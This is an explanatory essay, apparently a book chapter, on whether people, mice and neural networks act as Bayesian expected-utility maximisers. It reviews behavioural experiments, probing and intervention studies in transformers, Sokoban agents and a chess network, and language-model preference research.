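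The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made this objection in 2012, when they called many Bayesian models "just-so stories". They also complained that researchers seldom compare these models with non-Bayesian ones. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised Bayesian theories that explain behaviour by the structure of the environment and ignore psychological mechanisms.

Thomas Griffiths and other defenders replied that a Bayesian model describes a problem and its ideal solution, and that they were not claiming that people are optimal or that brains carry out the calculation. They also said that particular models make testable predictions even though the general framework can't be refuted. Their reply answers the charge that Bayesian psychology is untestable, but it also means that a successful model supports only the behavioural reading, unless its defenders add a claim about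 mechanism and find separate evidence for it.

Experimenters can restrict the theorist's choices by measuring the likelihoods beforehand, as in the experiment on sight and touch, or by imposing a prior, as Körding and Wolpert did. They can also compare the Bayesian model with serious rivals. *Point Estimate Observers* (Schütt, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) does this for five tasks in which people sort what they see into categories. The Bayesian model adds up the probabilities of all the states in a category. The rival model, the *point estimate observer*, uses only the most probable state in each category.

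The Bayesian and the point estimate observer usually agree. Suppose, however, that a machine is sound with probability 0.3 and otherwise has a fault in one of ten parts, each with probability 0.07. The Bayesian adds the fault probabilities to get 0.7 and concludes that the machine is probably faulty. The point estimate observer compares 0.3 with each 0.07 and concludes that it is sound. In the experiments, the point estimate observer described people better than the Bayesian did on two tasks, equally well on two, and much worse on one. None of the general models that Schütt and colleagues compared did well on every task.

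Experiments can therefore refute a particular Bayesian model, if the model specifies its prior, likelihood and utilities, but they can't confirm the algorithmic reading. Schütt and colleagues left out one approximate method, expectation propagation, because it gave the same answers as exact Bayesian inference on their tasks, so no amount of data from those tasks could have distinguished the two.

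### Deciding from a single sample

An agent can also avoid calculating a posterior by drawing samples from it. For example, the owner might imagine a machine that would have produced the beep, and act as if hers were in the same condition. If 69 per cent of the machines she imagines are faulty, she will judge hers faulty after 69 per cent of beeps. An agent that picks the more probable answer would judge it faulty after every beep.

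Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that it can be best to decide from very few samples. Suppose an agent faces many questions with two possible answers, and the correct posterior is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it goes with the majority of its samples, its accuracy is as follows:

| Samples | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70.0% |
| 5 | 71.4% |
| unlimited | 75.0% |

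Taking three samples instead of one takes longer and improves accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points. If each sample takes a second, one sample gives more correct answers per hour than three when the rest of each decision takes less than 39 seconds. An agent that wants as many correct answers as possible may therefore do best by deciding almost at random on close questions.

This theory makes averages even harder to interpret. If a hundred owners hear a beep and each acts on one sample, about 69 will judge the machine faulty, so the group's answers match the posterior although no individual has calculated it. Repeated answers from the same person are better evidence, but only if she draws a new sample each time. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, she will look more certain than she is.

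### Preferences that run in a circle

Choice experiments test the other half of the account. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce circular preferences with these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

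Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number and the chance of winning as a black sector of a disc. Neighbouring gambles had nearly identical discs, so Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference in chances and choose the bigger prize. The difference in chances between a and e was easy to see, so he expected the same people to choose the gamble with the better chance.

He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had each of them choose 20 times between every pair. One student chose a over b 15 times, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but chose a over e only three times. Five of the eight departed significantly from the rule that if someone usually chooses x over y and y over z, she will usually choose x over z. In interviews, the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

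Tversky selected both the gambles and the students, so his experiment shows that circular choices can happen, not that they are common. When he tried the original gambles on 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern. With larger differences between the chances of winning, only six did.

Tversky proposed that people make such choices by comparing two gambles one feature at a time, without giving either gamble a score of its own. If each gamble had a fixed utility, and people chose the better one more than half the time, their usual choices could not be circular. The circular choices therefore rule out argmax with fixed utilities, and also softmax with fixed utilities and equal default probabilities.

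Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that people's preferences may change between trials and still be transitive on each. They describe a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is nearer. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over several weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. On any given day, though, her preferences are transitive because she ranks the three places by distance.

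Changing preferences can't explain every possible pattern. For any three options, they must satisfy

$$P_{xy}+P_{yz}-P_{xz}\le 1$$

where P_xy is how often the person chooses x over y. Regenwetter and colleagues tested this condition on Tversky's data and on results from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found no more violations than chance would produce, and concluded that preferences are generally transitive. *Risky decision making* likewise describes the evidence for intransitive preferences as indecisive, because transitive preferences that vary or include mistakes could also explain it.

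We can check this against the student's choices. No transitive ranking puts a above b, b above c, c above d, d above e and e above a. At least one of these five comparisons must fail each time, so their frequencies can add up to at most 4. The student's add up to 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 4.10. With only 20 choices per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.19, so the excess could easily be chance.

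However, to get so close to the limit, the student would have had to switch almost entirely among five rankings, including "c, d, e, a, b" and "d, e, a, b, c". It is hard to think of a reason to hold these rankings, whereas Tversky's rule explains the choices directly, and another student described following such a rule. Regenwetter and colleagues show that the data don't prove that preferences are intransitive, but this doesn't make changing preferences the better explanation. Even if preferences did change, the students' utilities would have to change between trials, so a single utility function doesn't describe them.

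### Testing language models

Language models are easier to test than people in one respect, because an experimenter can ask a model the same question thousands of times in separate conversations, each time without access to its earlier answers.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used this approach in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave models, including GPT-4o, pairs of outcomes described in words and made them choose which they preferred. They then fitted a utility with an average μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

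$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In more capable models, this formula fitted the choices better and there were fewer cycles. These models also valued lotteries more nearly at the average utility of their outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

The main criticism is that a model's apparent preferences can shift with the format of the question. For example, a model might always pick the first option. If we ask about each pair in both orders and average the answers, this model appears exactly indifferent between all outcomes, although its answers have nothing to do with the outcomes. Asking in both orders therefore stops position from creating a false preference, but doesn't show that the model has a real one. Forcing the model to choose also hides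 any gaps in its preferences, as it does with people.

The coherence is real despite these problems, since arbitrary answers would not fit a single utility function across hundreds of outcomes. But the fitted utilities describe the model's answers to one kind of question. We should test whether they describe the model more generally by using them to predict its choices when the wording changes, when it may decline to choose, and when it has to act instead of stating a preference. Such predictions would sometimes fail for people too.

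Tests of updating have been less favourable. Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2025) had language models recommend flights to a user over several rounds and infer the user's preferences from their choices. The models' predictions improved less with each round than Bayes' rule would allow, and less than people's did. Training models to imitate the predictions of a Bayesian program improved their flight recommendations and their performance on other tasks.

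Memorising answers can't easily explain the improvement on new tasks. The improvement also shows that training on answers alone can bring a network closer to Bayesian behaviour. But the training didn't specify how the network should reach those answers, so the network may have learned to calculate posteriors or found a shortcut that works across similar tasks. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with more capable ones, so the scores may be out of date.

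We can also test whether a model acts on the beliefs it states. Suppose we describe the workshop's machine and its costs to a model after a silent test. In one conversation it gives the probability of a fault as 0.03, and in another it pays 30 to replace the machine. Running the machine would cost only 3 on average at that probability, so the model can't be using both the stated probability and our costs to minimise expected cost. Before attributing the mismatch to its beliefs, we would have to check that it accepted our costs and didn't, for example, add one for the danger of a breakdown.

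A model that passes this test may have learned Bayes' rule from textbooks and write out the calculation before it answers. To find out whether its decision depends on the written steps, we could make it answer without them, or change a number in them and see whether the decision changes. If the model acts consistently only when it can write out the steps, the standard account describes the model together with its written steps, but not its immediate responses.

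## Measurements inside brains and neural networks

Researchers can look for the mechanism behind an agent's choices by recording and changing the activity of neurons in animals and of units in artificial networks. An agent passes the *decoding test* if an observer can read the posterior from its internal activity. It passes the *intervention test* if changing that activity changes its behaviour as the altered belief would. It passes the *valuation test* if it chooses by computing a value for each available action and comparing the values. The informational reading requires only the decoding test, while the algorithmic reading requires all three.

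### How the tests work

Take again a network that manages the workshop with ten tests per machine and varying prices. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. We record the activity g after many different sets of test results, then fit weights w and a constant c so that

$$w\cdot g+c$$

comes as close as possible to the logarithm of the odds of a fault. If the probe also gives the right answer for results we didn't use in the fitting, the network's activity contains this information in a simple form.

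Decoding the log odds from a network is weak evidence without a comparison. Each beep multiplies the odds of a fault by 9 and each silence divides them by 9, so the log odds are a weighted sum of the ten results, and a probe fitted to the raw results would succeed without any network. Researchers therefore compare their probes with others fitted to the raw input or to an untrained network. Even if the probe on the trained network does better, the network may carry the information without using it.

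An *intervention* changes the activity and leaves the rest of the network running as usual. After ten silent tests, we could add a multiple of w to the activity until the probe gives a fault probability of 0.5. Running the machine would then cost 50 on average, so if the network uses this quantity as its belief, it should now replace the machine at a price of 30 and still run it at a price of 60. If it replaces the machine at any price, we have probably changed something closer to the action than to the belief.

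For the valuation test, we would look for two internal quantities, one that tracks the expected cost of running the machine and one that tracks the cost of replacing it. The network's choice should switch when we change which is larger. A network that only compares the fault probability with a threshold set by the price could pass the decoding and intervention tests but not this one.

### A prior in the mouse brain

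*Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings from 242 brain regions in mice doing the same task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The probability that the pattern appeared on the right was 0.8 in some blocks of trials and 0.2 in others. Each block lasted between 20 and 100 trials, and the mouse got no signal when a new one began. On some trials the pattern had zero contrast, so the mouse could rely only on its prior.

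The mice chose correctly on 58.7 per cent of these invisible trials. An observer that estimates the prior by Bayes' rule and then chooses each side with the estimated probability would be right 61.1 per cent of the time. Always choosing the likelier side would do better still, so the mice did not maximise their accuracy, although their estimates were useful.

Findling and colleagues used linear probes to decode the Bayes-optimal prior from brain activity in the half-second before each pattern could appear. Both the prior and brain activity change slowly, and two slowly changing quantities often correlate by chance. The researchers therefore compared how well the probes decoded the real prior with how well they decoded priors from simulated sessions. They found the prior in 73 regions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. These included early visual and motor areas as well as areas associated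 with decisions. Video of the mice showed that posture and movement could not fully explain the signal.

However, the mice did not seem to calculate the Bayes-optimal prior. A running average of each mouse's own recent choices explained its behaviour better, with each choice counting for about a sixth less than the one after it. The two methods differ after mistakes. Suppose the pattern is invisible and on the right, and the mouse turns the wheel as if it were on the left. A Bayesian would infer from the error noise that the pattern was on the right, and would raise her probability for the right. The running average would shift to the left, because the mouse chose left. The mice did worse on invisible trials after errors, as the running average predicts, and simulated choices based on their decoded brain activity showed the same drop.

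At the rate of forgetting that fitted the mice, this simpler rule performs only 1.9 per cent below the Bayes-optimal estimate. But it doesn't satisfy the informational reading, because two histories with the same choices but different patterns give the same average even though their posteriors differ. The rest of the brain may hold the information that the average leaves out, and the decoded signal also depended on past patterns.

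The recordings therefore pass the decoding test for something close to a prior, in animals that nobody designed for the task, but they do not pass the intervention test. When the stimulus was invisible, mice chose the right side more often if the decoded prior favoured it. This is a correlation, and the signal could also reflect preparation for a movement. Findling and colleagues reply that what matters is whether the signal has the properties of a prior, such as predicting choices and depending on the last five or six trials. Those properties support calling it a prior, but they don't show which regions use it to choose.

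There is less evidence about values. Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, trained male mice to distinguish high tones from low ones and varied the rewards for the two answers between blocks of trials. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex represented the sum of a signal for the reward the mouse expected beforehand and a signal for its choice. A brain that compared expected utilities would need signals of this kind. But these neurons might help to make the decision or might only record it, so the finding doesn't pass the valuation test.

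### Networks trained on many small tasks

Researchers know an artificial network's training data exactly and can calculate the correct posterior. They can *meta-train* a network by giving it many short tasks drawn at random, so that it learns to adapt to a new one from a few observations. In 2019 Pedro Ortega and colleagues argued that this training produces Bayes-optimal behaviour.

The argument is short for prediction. Suppose each task is a coin with an unknown bias θ, and the network gives a probability q(x|h) to the next result x after a history h. If its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, its average penalty after h is

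$$-\sum_x P(x\mid h)\,\log q(x\mid h)$$

where P(x|h) is how often x follows h across all the coins. This is lowest when q equals P, and by the laws of probability

$$P(x\mid h)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h)\,P(x\mid\theta)$$

The right side is the average of the coins' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If every bias is equally common, the best prediction after three heads and a tail is a 4/6 probability of heads on the next toss. Training therefore pushes the network towards Bayesian answers without supplying Bayes' rule, so this is a case of amortised inference.

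Ortega and colleagues also claimed that the network's memory would track the statistics a Bayesian needs, such as the numbers of heads and tails. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested both claims on ten prediction tasks and four *bandit* tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. It used recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that of the Bayes-optimal agents.

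To compare the agents' internal states, Mikulik and colleagues trained one small network to translate the Bayesian agent's states into the trained network's states, and another to translate back. They then calculated the outputs from the translated states. For the coins, this means turning "three heads, one tail" into a pattern of activity and checking that the trained network then gives heads a probability of about 0.67. The two kinds of agent could approximately simulate each other.

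The match between states is weaker evidence than the match between outputs. Translation often worked about as well for untrained networks, probably because even a random recurrent network keeps a scrambled record of its inputs, which a flexible translator can unscramble. The match between outputs depends on what the trained network does with its state. This comes close to passing the intervention test, but the translated belief was always the one the history already supported. A stricter experiment would insert the state for a different history and check whether later predictions followed from it.

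In the bandit tasks, the Bayes-optimal agent plays the slot machine with the highest *Gittins index*, a score that includes the value of learning more about that machine. Mikulik and colleagues compared the network's rewards with this agent's, but a network could earn the same rewards without computing a score for either machine. They also used only tasks with known exact solutions and networks with layers of 32 or 256 units.

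*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the meta-training procedure and obtained agents that were sensitive to risk and acted differently in situations they lacked knowledge about. A Bayes-optimal agent that maximises expected reward has neither property. Meta-training therefore produces agents that fit the standard account when the training objective is an average over a fixed set of tasks, while other objectives produce agents that do not.

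### The shape of beliefs in a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, draw on earlier inputs directly instead of carrying one state forward. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from processes with hidden states. They then looked for the posterior over those states in the networks' activity.

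One process, Mess3, has three hidden states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05, and then prints a letter. In state 1, the letter is A with probability 0.85, and B or C with probability 0.075 each. The most likely letter is B in state 2 and C in state 3, with the same probabilities.

An observer who has seen nothing gives each mode a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, Bayes' rule gives 0.85 for mode 1 and 0.075 for each of the others. Before the next letter, she allows for a change of mode, which lowers mode 1 to 0.7725 and raises modes 2 and 3 to 0.11375 each. If the next letter is B, she multiplies these by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075, then divides by their sum:

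| Letters seen | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

We can plot each belief as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one mode. Each new letter maps the whole triangle into a smaller one near one corner. After many letters there are triangles within triangles, so the points form a fractal.

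Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the three probabilities. The resulting points formed the same fractal, typically within about 0.02 of the correct positions. The pattern emerged gradually as the transformer trained. It also appeared when they fitted the map to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the points collapsed into the centre.

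A second process shows that the network keeps more information than it needs for its next prediction. The process repeats a cycle of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where the cycle begins gives the second bit even odds whatever the first was, but she has to remember the first to predict the third. Distances between the network's decoded beliefs closely matched distances between the correct posteriors (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The beliefs were spread over several layers, so Shai and colleagues had to combine the layers to decode them.

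These transformers pass the decoding test more convincingly than any other system here, because the theory predicted an intricate pattern in advance. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network carries out Bayesian updates. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly, which means that a failed linear probe doesn't prove the posterior is missing.

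A transformer is unlikely to apply the updating rule one letter at a time. This one reads up to ten letters but has only four layers, so it can't use one layer for each update. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that *attention*, the operation that brings in information from earlier positions, performs a partial form of Bayesian updating that processes the letters in parallel.

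Adding up the evidence from two As shows why this differs from the exact rule. The latest A, taken alone, raises the probability of mode 1 by 0.517, from 0.333 to 0.850. The earlier A, allowing for a possible change of mode since, raises it by 0.439. If we add both to 0.333, we get 1.289, which can't be a probability. The exact rule gives 0.975, so later steps would have to correct the sum. A network that works this way can end with an accurate posterior, as the informational reading requires, without applying Bayes' rule to each letter in turn.

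It is unclear how far the result extends. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. A process that generated natural language would have far too many hidden states for a language model to store a probability for each. The model would have to compress this information, and the theory doesn't yet predict which distinctions would be lost.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

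The standard account covers choice as well as belief. Research on choice has concentrated on games, where an investigator knows which plans are good. In Sokoban, for example, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the box-pushing game Sokoban from rewards, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. For each square, linear probes on the network's activations predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. They predicted these directions far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predicted directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets,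 and the routes improved when the player was forced to stand still for five steps while the network kept running.

The interventions used levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. Bush and colleagues added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction that led onto the long route. The player then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer, when the routes were for the player, and in 56 to 81 per cent when they were for a box. Random changes of similar size produced the long route in at most 34 per cent of attempts. The network therefore passes a version of the intervention test for plans.

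The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which a direct but blocked route appears in the network's activity, and a longer route that works then replaces it. They suggest that the network evaluates the routes, but they include no measured value for either one.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the mechanism in the weights of a similar network. Some groups of units, which they call *path channels*, each represent one direction of movement, with one unit for every square. High activity at a square means a box or the player will leave it in that direction. Some weights extend these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it.

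Where two routes leave the same square, their path channels inhibit each other, and the stronger one soon suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the result as approximately an argmax. When they cut the inhibiting connections, both routes stayed active. Of these networks, this one comes closest to passing the valuation test, because rival options have internal scores that determine which one stays active.

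But the scores aren't the utilities of the plans. The game deducts 0.1 points for each step, so a plan's value should fall with its length, but the activity in the path channels doesn't. The network usually chooses short routes because they join up first. If each round of computation adds a square at both ends, a 6-square route is complete after three rounds and a 10-square route after five. By then, the short route has begun to suppress the long one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

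When the race gives the right result, the network acts as if it compared lengths, so it fits the behavioural reading. Changing the timing reveals that it runs a race instead. Taufeeque and colleagues still compare the activity to a learned value function, and call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. That seems a reasonable name for a network that builds and prunes plans, but such a network needn't maximise expected utility. A test in Sokoban couldn't show that it does, because each move has a certain result and there are no probabilities to weigh.

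The mechanism appeared in four other networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained separately. All had the same architecture, and its layers share the board's grid layout. This makes square-by-square plans unusually easy for a network to learn and for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether general-purpose agents learn to plan in general environments.

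### Look-ahead in a chess engine

Leela Chess Zero is a better test of scale because its developers built it to win at chess rather than for research. The full engine searches through future moves, but its network can also choose a move without search, from a single evaluation of the board.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a network with 109 million parameters on puzzles with one winning first move. It used *activation patching*, copying the network's activity from a run on a slightly altered board into a run on the original puzzle. Patching the activity at the square where the player's second move would land would cut a 50 per cent probability of the winning first move to 13 per cent. Patching the most important unrelated square would cut it to about 37 per cent. A probe identified the player's second move correctly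 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network.

These results pass the decoding and intervention tests for a single future line of play. Jenner and colleagues state that they did not test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and represents alternative sequences of moves. To compute an argmax, the network would also have to assign values to these sequences and play the first move of the best one.

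In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move a chess network would play if it stopped after each layer and skipped the rest. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The network solved 23,601 puzzles that met similar criteria. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was still working in the puzzles the network failed, and blocking it made the winning move even less likely.

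Leela's network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues used it to rate the positions after the winning move and after the move that the network chose. In 97.0 per cent of the failures, it rated the position after the winning move higher. So in these puzzles the network does not play the move that its own value estimates favour. The ratings came from running the network again on each new position, so it doesn't have them when it picks a move in one pass, but an argmax over its options would need them.

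Late layers seem to add a bias towards safe play. Most of the puzzles the network failed required a sacrifice, and it usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activity in a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had failed. Across a general set of puzzles, the same change raised its success rate from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, though it also made the network fail some puzzles it had previously solved.

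This bias is hard to reconcile with the standard account, even as a prior based on ordinary games, where most sacrifices are mistakes. Almost half of the failures were puzzles that end in checkmate, and a forced checkmate should outweigh any such prior. The training objective doesn't explain the failures either. Leela's network learns to imitate the search program, and in these positions the search devoted an average of 93.1 per cent of its effort to the winning move.

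With enough search, the full engine finds most of the moves that the network misses. The algorithmic reading is closer to the truth for the engine, because programmers wrote a procedure that visits alternative positions and collects estimates of their value. The network alone seems to combine look-ahead with rules of thumb, which sometimes override the look-ahead.

### World models or local rules

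A network made entirely of rules of thumb could do well without a unified picture of the world. Each rule would cover some situations, and the rules could contradict one another. Sandmann and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of such rules instead of a general method.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) introduces a test for this called an *inductive bias probe*, which examines how a trained model generalises when it learns something new. Suppose we teach the network that manages the workshop an arbitrary label, "blue", for a machine that beeped on its first five tests out of ten. A network that represents machines by their number of beeps should also apply the label to a machine that beeped on its last five, because both are in the same state, but a network with separate rules for separate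 patterns may not. The researchers repeat this with many small invented datasets and check whether the model's guesses are consistent with the states of the proposed world model.

Models that predicted their training data very well often failed this test. One had learned to predict the orbits of planets, but did not apply Newton's mechanics when Vafa and colleagues adapted it to new physics tasks. They concluded that such models behave as if they had learned rules specific to each task. Accurate prediction in one format is therefore not enough to infer a general world model. This is consistent with the theorems of Richens and colleagues, which apply only to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals. However, the test measures what a model learns from new training, so a failure could also mean that the model has the right knowledge in a form that the new training doesn't use.

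Local rules can also together form a world model. In the Sokoban network, the weights that extend a path apply to one square and its neighbours, and no part of the network simulates the whole game. But the same weights operate at every square and correctly encode where each push would move a box. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.
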